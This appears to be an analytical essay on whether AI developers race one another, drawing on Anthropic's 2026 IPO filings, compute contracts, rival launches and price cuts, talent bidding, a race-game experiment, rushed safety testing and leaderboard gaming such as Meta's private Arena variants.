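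The prospectus discusses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Anthropic might want faster research even without close rivals, but this claim only makes sense if it has them, so it fits the definition of racing better than anything in the company's sales figures. The claim does not show whether Anthropic fears OpenAI or DeepSeek more. Sacra lists OpenAI as the most direct competitor, followed by Google and then Chinese developers, which it presents as sellers of cheaper models.

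Anthropic also describes this plan as dangerous. In the November amendment, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It might recognise such an acceleration only afterwards, and a flaw in one model could pass into successors built with that model's help, according to passages in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026). These warnings are partly legal routine, but few companies list their main plan for staying competitive among their serious risks. Mowshowitz finds that the company would accept limits on its pace only if they applied across the industry.

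### How finance creates pressure for speed

The financial pressure on AI developers begins with the need to buy computing capacity years before using it. Chip factories and power connections take a long time to build, and suppliers charge less to customers who commit early. Anthropic's deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, for example, covers 2027 to 2031. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. That spending and $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations were the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

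Anthropic must pay for the computing it has contracted for, whether or not its forecasts come true. It has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue ($16.956 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion). In that quarter it took in $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep the same ratio with a computing bill of $69.8 billion, it would need about $120 billion in revenue. That is 50% more than the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra estimates its sales had reached by the end of October. The calculation is rough because payments for equipment do not all count as costs in the year they fall due, but Anthropic also told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

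Customers have made no matching commitment. Herrera and Kahn report that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, although Anthropic is offering discounts to those who commit for several years. Companies often use both Claude and OpenAI's models, and move work between them as new releases change which is better. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A good model is therefore not enough to keep a customer, but a developer with a worse one is likely to lose business quickly.

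Anthropic may have experienced some of this in the summer of 2026. Its revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz thinks one reason for the slowdown was that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. However, price cuts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, demand may dip in summer, and no company can grow by 144% a quarter for long. The slowdown is consistent with customers switching to the best model, but it is a poor measure of how many did.

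A developer in this position has good reason to release its next model early, both to keep customers and to earn more from capacity it has already paid for. If the model sells well, the developer reserves more capacity, which increases its bill. Anthropic's commitment to Google grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its two filings.

Shareholders expect more growth than is needed to pay the suppliers. For an investor who bought at the $1.5 trillion valuation to earn 10% a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.4 trillion at the end. At 25 times annual profit, that value would require a profit of $97 billion. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $390 billion, nearly six times its third-quarter rate. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that users would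 also have to stop switching between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's shareholders can't easily punish it for missing such targets. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the law requires the company to balance profit against its public purpose. Its computing suppliers have a firmer claim because their contracts don't include this balancing requirement.

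Even so, Anthropic could afford to delay a new model briefly. Three months of commitments come to about $17 billion, and it had almost eight times that in cash and short-term investments before going public. Its existing models would also keep earning money during the delay. Financial pressure can therefore explain a company's plan to grow as fast as possible over several years better than it can justify skipping a month of safety tests.

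Not all of this pressure comes from competition between developers. If every developer delayed its next model by six months, none would lose customers to a better model, but they would all still have bills to pay. Customers might also spend less on AI overall. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain found many disappointed with their savings from AI. Even a monopolist would have reason to hurry if it had hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments, though developers took on many of those commitments because they expected competition.

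### How much do governments pay?

Governments contribute little by comparison, but announcements of public contracts can make the amounts look larger than they are. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that let it spend up to $200 million with each company. When it announced OpenAI's agreement, it had committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the maximum.

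The first three rows of the table assume, very generously, that the company received the full $200 million in a single year.

| Comparison | Public money | Private or total money | Public as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $0.2 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $0.2 billion | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate | $0.2 billion | $67.8 billion | 0.3% |
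| Federal AI research against big-company capital expenditure | about $5 billion | $730 billion | 0.7% |

These companies have other government customers, so the rows do not show their total public revenue. According to Anthropic's prospectus, no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. American accounting rules count the whole federal government as one customer in this disclosure, so Anthropic's direct federal sales must have been below $3.3 billion in that period. They were probably far lower, given the company's dispute with the Pentagon. This limit does not cover agencies' purchases of Claude through contractors or cloud companies.

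The last row compares the midpoint of the four companies' spending forecasts with the 2025 federal budget request, which included roughly $3 billion for civilian AI research and $1.8 billion for AI at the Pentagon. The comparison is imperfect because the years differ, most of the public money goes to research far from the frontier, much of the private money pays for ordinary computing, and the public figure excludes secret budgets. Even if the true public figure were ten times as high, it would be only about 7% of what the four companies plan to spend. Anthropic spent nearly four times the requested federal amount on computing in nine months.

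Governments also help AI companies in ways that direct spending doesn't count. Since 2025, American tax law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which helps anyone buying chips, though Congress did not write the rule only for AI. Export controls weaken Chinese competitors at no cost to the Treasury. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the government a discount, offering federal agencies their products for a dollar for the first year. They evidently wanted something besides immediate revenue, perhaps influence, future contracts or the satisfaction of helping their country.

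### Stargate and the Gulf states

Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI, is harder to classify. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 alongside Altman and the heads of the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI and protect national security. The partners said they intended to spend $100 billion immediately and $500 billion over four years. The money was to come from private companies and an Abu Dhabi fund, while Trump offered help with electricity and permits.

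Construction of the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was under way in 2024, before anyone presented the project as a national one. OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was supplying. At least that first site did not depend on the geopolitical argument, though the argument may have mattered more for later sites if it helped them get permits and power sooner.

The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and it helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's state fund joined an earlier Anthropic round. MGX's investments in three competitors suggest that it wants a share of the profits and good relations with whoever wins, more than victory for any one company. Abu Dhabi also wants chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a vast data-centre campus there, and the Emirates promised to finance American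 data centres of at least the same size. Washington made the deal partly to keep the Gulf from relying on Chinese technology. The same investment can therefore serve a fund's interest in profit, the Emirates' interest in influence and Washington's interest in containing China.

In a leaked message that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators, because staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He had no reason to expect credit for this, and it fits awkwardly with his public argument that democracies should control AI. The message suggests that he put the need for capital ahead of his geopolitical principles when the two conflicted. Amodei could reply that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to make AI safer, in which case the money serves the mission motive.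 But the amount Anthropic needed to stay there depended on what OpenAI, Google and other rivals were spending.

### Do investors expect help from the state?

This private money may depend on the state more than it appears to, because investors may expect the government to rescue a leading AI company in trouble, or to favour it for its strategic value. There is some evidence that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had at least considered what government support would be worth. In November 2025 she suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

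Anthropic's recent history, however, suggests that investors were not paying mainly for the government's favour. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two went to court. Anthropic lists the Pentagon among the dangers to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Revenue was also growing rapidly, which may have hidden a loss of value from the dispute.

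Share prices are also poor evidence of whether investors expect a government rescue, because a bailout usually protects lenders and leaves shareholders with little. Interest rates on data-centre loans would be more informative, particularly if lenders charged less for projects the government had praised. An investor who counts on state support still wants a profit, so the geopolitical motive in that case belongs to the state. It would still matter for the race, because the end of rivalry with China might then make AI companies less valuable and leave them less to spend.

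### Belief in AI and the wish for profit

Companies may also spend so far ahead of revenue because their leaders believe in AI and give little thought to profit. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue. Alphabet kept its spending plans in October while its shares were falling. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than that of spending too much. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

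Heavy early losses don't distinguish the two explanations, because someone who cares only about money will also spend ahead of revenue if they expect AI to be immensely profitable. Pichai and Zuckerberg were describing a bet in which missing out would be worse than wasting money. That is a commercial calculation, although it depends on a high opinion of the technology. Observers could tell the two explanations apart if a company kept spending after its leaders had stopped expecting a return, or gave up profit for some other aim. Anthropic's donation matching and its legal duty to the public are modest examples of giving up profit for another aim.

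Belief probably matters more for the people who run the companies than for those who finance them. Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, and Alphabet's founders hold a majority of that company's, so both companies can spend advertising profits on an unpopular plan for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them. Their founders may want to cure diseases or keep AI safe, but Anthropic still has to find $69.8 billion for its suppliers within a year, and most potential funders will want to know when they will get their money back.

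## Which rivals do AI companies react to when they release, price and hire?

Whatever an AI company says about China, every few weeks it has to decide when to release a model, what to charge for it and what to pay the people who build it. The table lists twelve such decisions from 2025 and 2026, each made around the time of a rival's move. The rival's country is only a partial guide to motive, because a company losing customers to a Chinese competitor has the same commercial reason to respond as one losing them to a competitor in California.

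| Date | Move | Rival's move | Rival's country | Evidence of a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI promises earlier releases and gives free users a reasoning model | DeepSeek releases R1 | China | Altman's post, though OpenAI had already scheduled the model |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases open-weight models | DeepSeek and others release theirs | China | Altman's admission in January that OpenAI may have been wrong about open source |
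| August 2025 | OpenAI pays special bonuses to technical staff | Meta makes very large job offers | US | Altman's message to staff |
| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" and releases GPT-5.2 | Google releases Gemini 3 | US | Internal memo, though OpenAI denies a direct link to the release date |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI plans GPT-5.3-Codex for the same hour | US | Press report that Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes |
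| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | Anthropic releases a model a week earlier | US | Dates only |
| 30 July 2026 | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | DeepSeek sells similar models for less | China | OpenAI's own chart compares the two |
| 10 August 2026 | Anthropic makes a temporary low price permanent | OpenAI cuts prices | US | Dates only |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September | US | Identical price to Fable 5 |
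| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same day | US | Dates only |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI halves one of its charges on GPT-6.1 Sol | Anthropic prices Opus 5.5 | US | Same ratio between two prices |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | OpenAI sells Astra | US | Price 20% below Astra's |

### How often launches coincide by chance

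For several rows, the evidence is little more than two releases having close dates. Suppose a company's rivals make 40 releases a year between them, at random times. If a launch counts as close when it falls within two days of a rival's, before or after, the window is five days long. The expected number of rival releases in that window is 40 × 5 ÷ 365, or 0.55, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42%. So about two launches in five would look like reactions even if the companies ignored each other.

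Real launches cluster, which makes coincidences more common. If rivals release only on the roughly 250 working days in a year, the chance of a coincidence for a Wednesday launch rises to 55%.

Some same-day launches, though more striking, would also happen by chance. Woolf's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* shows that each company launched new models on four dates between late June and the end of September. At that rate, each would have 16 launch dates a year. If those dates fell at random across 250 working days, the two companies would launch on the same day about once a year (16 × 16 ÷ 250 = 1.02). They did so at least twice in 2026, and chance alone would produce two or more same-day launches in roughly a quarter of years.

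A company can't train a new model within days of a rival's announcement, but it can shift a release date slightly or change a price. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). TechCrunch reported that both had planned to publish at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic then moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. If so, Anthropic was certainly reacting to OpenAI, but neither company lost meaningful testing time. The evidence that OpenAI timed GPT-5.5 in response to a rival is weaker. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) points out that it came a week after Anthropic's latest model, but releases were so frequent that spring that a gap of about a week would be expected anyway.

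A document that names the rival is better evidence. So is a plan the company made public before the rival acted, because readers can compare it with what the company did afterward.

### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's schedule

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most popular free one in Apple's App Store and technology shares were falling. Altman called the model impressive and promised that "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, the first reasoning model it had offered to free users.

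OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek's R1, but it had already planned to launch around then. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman said that o3-mini would launch in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). The terms changed more than the date did. Altman announced free access on 23 January, and on 26 January he promised paying subscribers 100 queries a day, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) reports that subscribers got 150 when the model came out five days later. DeepSeek's free app is a plausible reason for both the free access and the higher limit, although OpenAI may have settled on free access earlier without saying so.

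Altman conceded in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, and said that OpenAI might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, two models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI had months to prepare them, so they are more convincing evidence than o3-mini that a Chinese rival changed OpenAI's plans.

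The day before o3-mini's release, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, told CNBC that the company's mission was to make sure the United States won the race. But any consumer business might offer higher limits and free access when a free competitor tops the App Store, and a French company in DeepSeek's position would probably have provoked the same response. The open-weight models fit the geopolitical motive a little better, since OpenAI gave them away, but they also gave developers a reason not to build their products on DeepSeek.

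### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, though it was counting on all three for revenue. Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. A former OpenAI researcher told the reporters that if Google's models became better, OpenAI would lose its business of selling model access to developers.

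The memo is very strong evidence of a reaction, because Altman was writing to his own employees, named the competition, and gave up near-term income. Altman also promised a model the following week that would beat Gemini, according to The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman’s ‘Code Red’ Response to OpenAI Competitors’ Gains*. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2.

It is less clear whether the code red made frontier AI advance any faster. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, said that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources helped. Moving people from agents to ChatGPT also slows work on agents. OpenAI declares code reds fairly freely. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that it does so when it wants staff to focus on one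 thing. Earlier ones responded to Anthropic's Claude and to DeepSeek, so OpenAI has reacted this way to at least one Chinese company as well as to American rivals.

### Who pushed prices down?

Developers charge businesses by the token, a word or part of a word. These prices fell so far in the summer and autumn of 2026 that Woolf was surprised and looked for an explanation. The three obvious possible explanations are cheaper computing, American competitors and Chinese open-weight models.

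OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, is the best test of whether lower costs explain price cuts, because the company published some of its efficiency gains. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cut as savings passed on to customers. A notice on the company's developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, says one improvement lowered serving costs by 20% and another raised efficiency by more than 15%. Together those would reduce costs by about 30% (0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70), far less than Luna's price cut. Terra, the mid-range model, got only a 20% cut, and Sol, the best one, got none. OpenAI may have made other savings it did not list, or Luna may have been overpriced when it launched three weeks earlier. Still, costs alone don't explain why the cheapest model got by far the largest cut.

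DeepSeek competes at the low-priced end of the market. In April it launched V4 Flash at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. VentureBeat reports that in May it made permanent a 75% price cut on the larger V4 Pro. The July cut lowered Luna's input price from seven times that of V4 Flash to 1.4 times. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have compared unfavorably with V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost. Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) reported in June that companies unhappy with their AI bills were already turning to cheaper models, some of them Chinese.

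Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, argues that Chinese competition was the main reason for the price cuts. That is probably right for Luna, though Luna also faced pressure from US rivals. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that in the same month Google released three models built for efficiency and Elon Musk's company priced Grok 4.5 at Luna's original rate. Two weeks before Luna's price was cut, Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported that OpenAI was considering cutting the price of its flagship software by 75% to counter both Claude and Chinese competitors.

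The two American leaders watched each other when pricing their most expensive models. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* were also Claude Fable's prices. Astra charged $1 per million tokens for cached text, which the model has already processed and which makes up most of the tokens used in long coding sessions. Fable 5, launched in June, had the same cached price. Anthropic had cut that price to 25 cents with Fable 5.1 two days before Astra appeared, but OpenAI did not follow. OpenAI therefore seems to have set its price against the June model, not in response to Fable 5.1.

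On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the discounted input and output prices of its predecessor, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 for a fifth less than Opus 5. A week later OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the cached price to 5% of the input price, the same ratio Anthropic had just adopted for Opus 5.5. In November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, which *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes as the company's answer to Astra. A cut from $50 to $40 makes sense as a response to a rival charging $50, but would be unlikely to win customers from one charging 28 cents.

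Both companies said in September that they were passing efficiency savings on to customers, and they probably were. Lower costs let them cut prices, but a company with no close competitor could have kept more of the savings as profit. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI.

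A price war counts as racing only if it also makes a company build faster or test less. Thin margins could speed up development by pushing a company to release a better model that it can charge more for, or slow it down by leaving less money for the next model.

### Bidding for researchers

Competition for staff has been almost entirely among American companies. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in spring 2025. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" group. Most of the first recruits Meta announced came from OpenAI, and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sums reported in newspapers vary widely in reliability.

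| Sum | What it was for | Where the figure comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $14 billion | Meta's stake in Scale AI | The companies | Confirmed, though it bought a share of a business as well as Wang's services |
| $100 million | Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Altman, on a podcast | Disputed by Meta and by one of its recruits |
| $250 million over four years | Pay for Matt Deitke, a young researcher | The New York Times | Press report |
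| Up to $1.5 billion over six years | An offer to Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines | The Wall Street Journal | Press report that Meta called inaccurate |

Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received such offers. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus.

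OpenAI's reaction is easier to establish than Meta's offers. In a message to staff that Wired published, Mark Chen wrote that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and said the company was adjusting pay. In August it gave special bonuses to about 1,000 employees, and The Verge reported that Altman cited movement in the market when he announced them. Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, said he would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one employee far more than an equally good colleague just because Meta happened to call one and not the other.

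Anthropic could do this partly because it was gaining people anyway. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and two other co-founders to OpenAI the following January.

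The domestic pattern has exceptions. The Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and named him chief AI scientist in December 2025. A different researcher, also named Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn and attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's hostile statements about China. Visas, language and security rules discourage moves between the two countries, so the scarcity of Chinese bids doesn't mean that American companies are unconcerned about Chinese talent. The bidding does show that Meta wanted OpenAI's researchers enough to pay very large sums for them, and it would have wanted them even if DeepSeek had never existed.

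### Does falling behind make people less careful?

Higher pay and lower prices don't in themselves harm safety, but a company may take more risks when it sees a rival pulling ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this with 338 people recruited online, using a game in which paired players choose between safe and unsafe development.

Each player represented a company. In every round, a Safe choice moved the player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the game's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a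 winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time in a 60% game had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers' registered predictions failed. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers added afterwards.

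In those analyses, the most reliable predictor of a player's choice was what the other player had just done. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for an effect of falling behind was weaker. When both had just played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with the leader more likely to choose Unsafe again. Overall, the data support the idea that people copy their rivals better than they support the claim in the paper's title.

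We also can't tell from the experiment how much having a rival makes people race, because every player had one. The payoffs favoured recklessness, too. Before any setback, two Unsafe players each earned 2 points a round and two Safe players each earned 1, so even players who trusted each other completely could gain by both choosing Unsafe. And the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an unsafe AI model could hurt people who had no part in building it.

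### Did rivalry shorten safety testing?

The clearest report about a real developer comes from the Financial Times, which wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before the planned release, compared with several months for GPT-4 two years earlier. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Efficiency gains could account for some of the difference, but they don't explain why people involved in the testing thought they had too little time.

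The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles how players in the experiment copied an Unsafe rival, but OpenAI set conditions, including that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed. The clause applies equally to American and Chinese rivals.

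The evidence is thinner for the launches of 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within hours of GPT-6 Sol. Nolan reports that Anthropic said the model had undergone the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. That is Anthropic's own assessment, and thorough testing can still be hurried. GPT-6 Sol may be more likely to have been rushed. Woolf thought it performed so poorly that he called it a dud, and OpenAI replaced it within a week. But a weak model is not necessarily unsafe, and OpenAI must have been well into work on the replacement before it released the original.

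Companies have also held models back while rivals moved ahead. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight models indefinitely for more safety tests, since the company could not recall them once people had downloaded them. Moonshot released its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, the same day, and a sceptic might suspect that OpenAI also wanted time to improve its models. OpenAI released them less than four weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave up sales by doing so, but it kept developing later models.

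OpenAI had reasons both to hurry the release of GPT-6 Astra and to be careful with it. The company had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But Astra was its first model with critical cybersecurity capability, and it was still recovering from an embarrassing attack, involving its own models, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI released Astra to a select group of customers first and restricted its use for advanced cyber tasks (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). However, Willison notes that OpenAI planned to open Astra to all paying subscribers over the following days, so the staged release gave Anthropic very little extra time.

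## Is being first a motive in itself?

AI companies tune models to climb public rankings and use computing power to work on mathematical problems, though neither result has an obvious buyer. This looks like the prestige motive, but it could also be commercial, because a famous model can help a company attract customers, researchers and investors. Evidence for prestige as a separate motive would be a company spending more to be first than it is likely to earn from being first.

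### How a model gets to the top

The best-known leaderboard, or public ranking of models, is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which started in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a rating and adjusts the ratings until they predict the votes as well as possible. On a chess-style scale, a model rated A beats one rated B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead therefore wins 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins just over 51%.

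Other rankings combine many tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis averages models' results on a set of exams into an Intelligence Index. The research group Epoch AI also puts models on a single scale, with a range of uncertainty around each score. It gives Claude 3 Opus 126.5 points, with a range of about 122 to 129, and the original GPT-4 126.2, with a range of about 121 to 130. We can't tell from these scores which model was better, but anyone ranking the models still has to put one of them first.

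A high rank helps a company because few buyers can test every model themselves. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that benchmarks also influence funding and the direction of research, and that the Arena leaderboard has enormous influence over the press and the industry. Some observers trust sales more than rankings. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calls revenue the hardest "benchmark" to game.

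### Llama 4 and the best of 27

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder reports that the experimental model's answers in them were longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena ranked the public version, it came 32nd, below GPT-4o and other models released months earlier (Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

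Meta did not clearly break a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not say that the model people could download would perform differently.

Singh and colleagues found that the problem went beyond one model. Arena let a few favoured developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. The researchers identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately in a single month before it released Llama 4. Their data, drawn from several sources, covered 2 million Arena votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

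Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical models and chance moves each rating up or down, with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ, so the company also learns which style voters like.

The large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain on Arena's live ranking might be smaller. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They disclose this, and say they began investigating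 after noticing that Arena showed their model less often than its rivals.

Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a developer that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that it will publish the identical model, and to make it available within two weeks of the score. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. These rules would have prevented the Llama 4 mix-up, but a company could follow them and still test many variants and publish the best. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, such as three.

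### Mathematics for credit

AI companies also compete in mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google entered officially, and the organisers certified its result. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without entering, and announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July (Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025)). Google announced its result the following Monday.

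In a post quoted by Willison, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company had waited to announce its result because the IMO board had asked AI labs to let experts verify the results and let the students have their acclaim. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes an IMO coordinator who said the jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's timing "rude and inappropriate". According to that account, OpenAI made its announcement before the closing ceremony, while *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places it just afterwards.

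OpenAI had a research reason for attempting the problems. A three-person team wanted to train a model to think for hours and write proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. But this doesn't explain the timing of the announcement, since the research would have been just as valuable if OpenAI had announced it on Monday.

OpenAI paid for most of the original problems in FrontierMath, a very hard test run by Epoch AI, and had access to many of them. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The o3 model released the following April scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, though it was a different version from the one OpenAI had announced and the test conditions differed. OpenAI could use a private set of hard problems for research, but a record score on a famous test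 is also good publicity.

### A rumour about Anthropic

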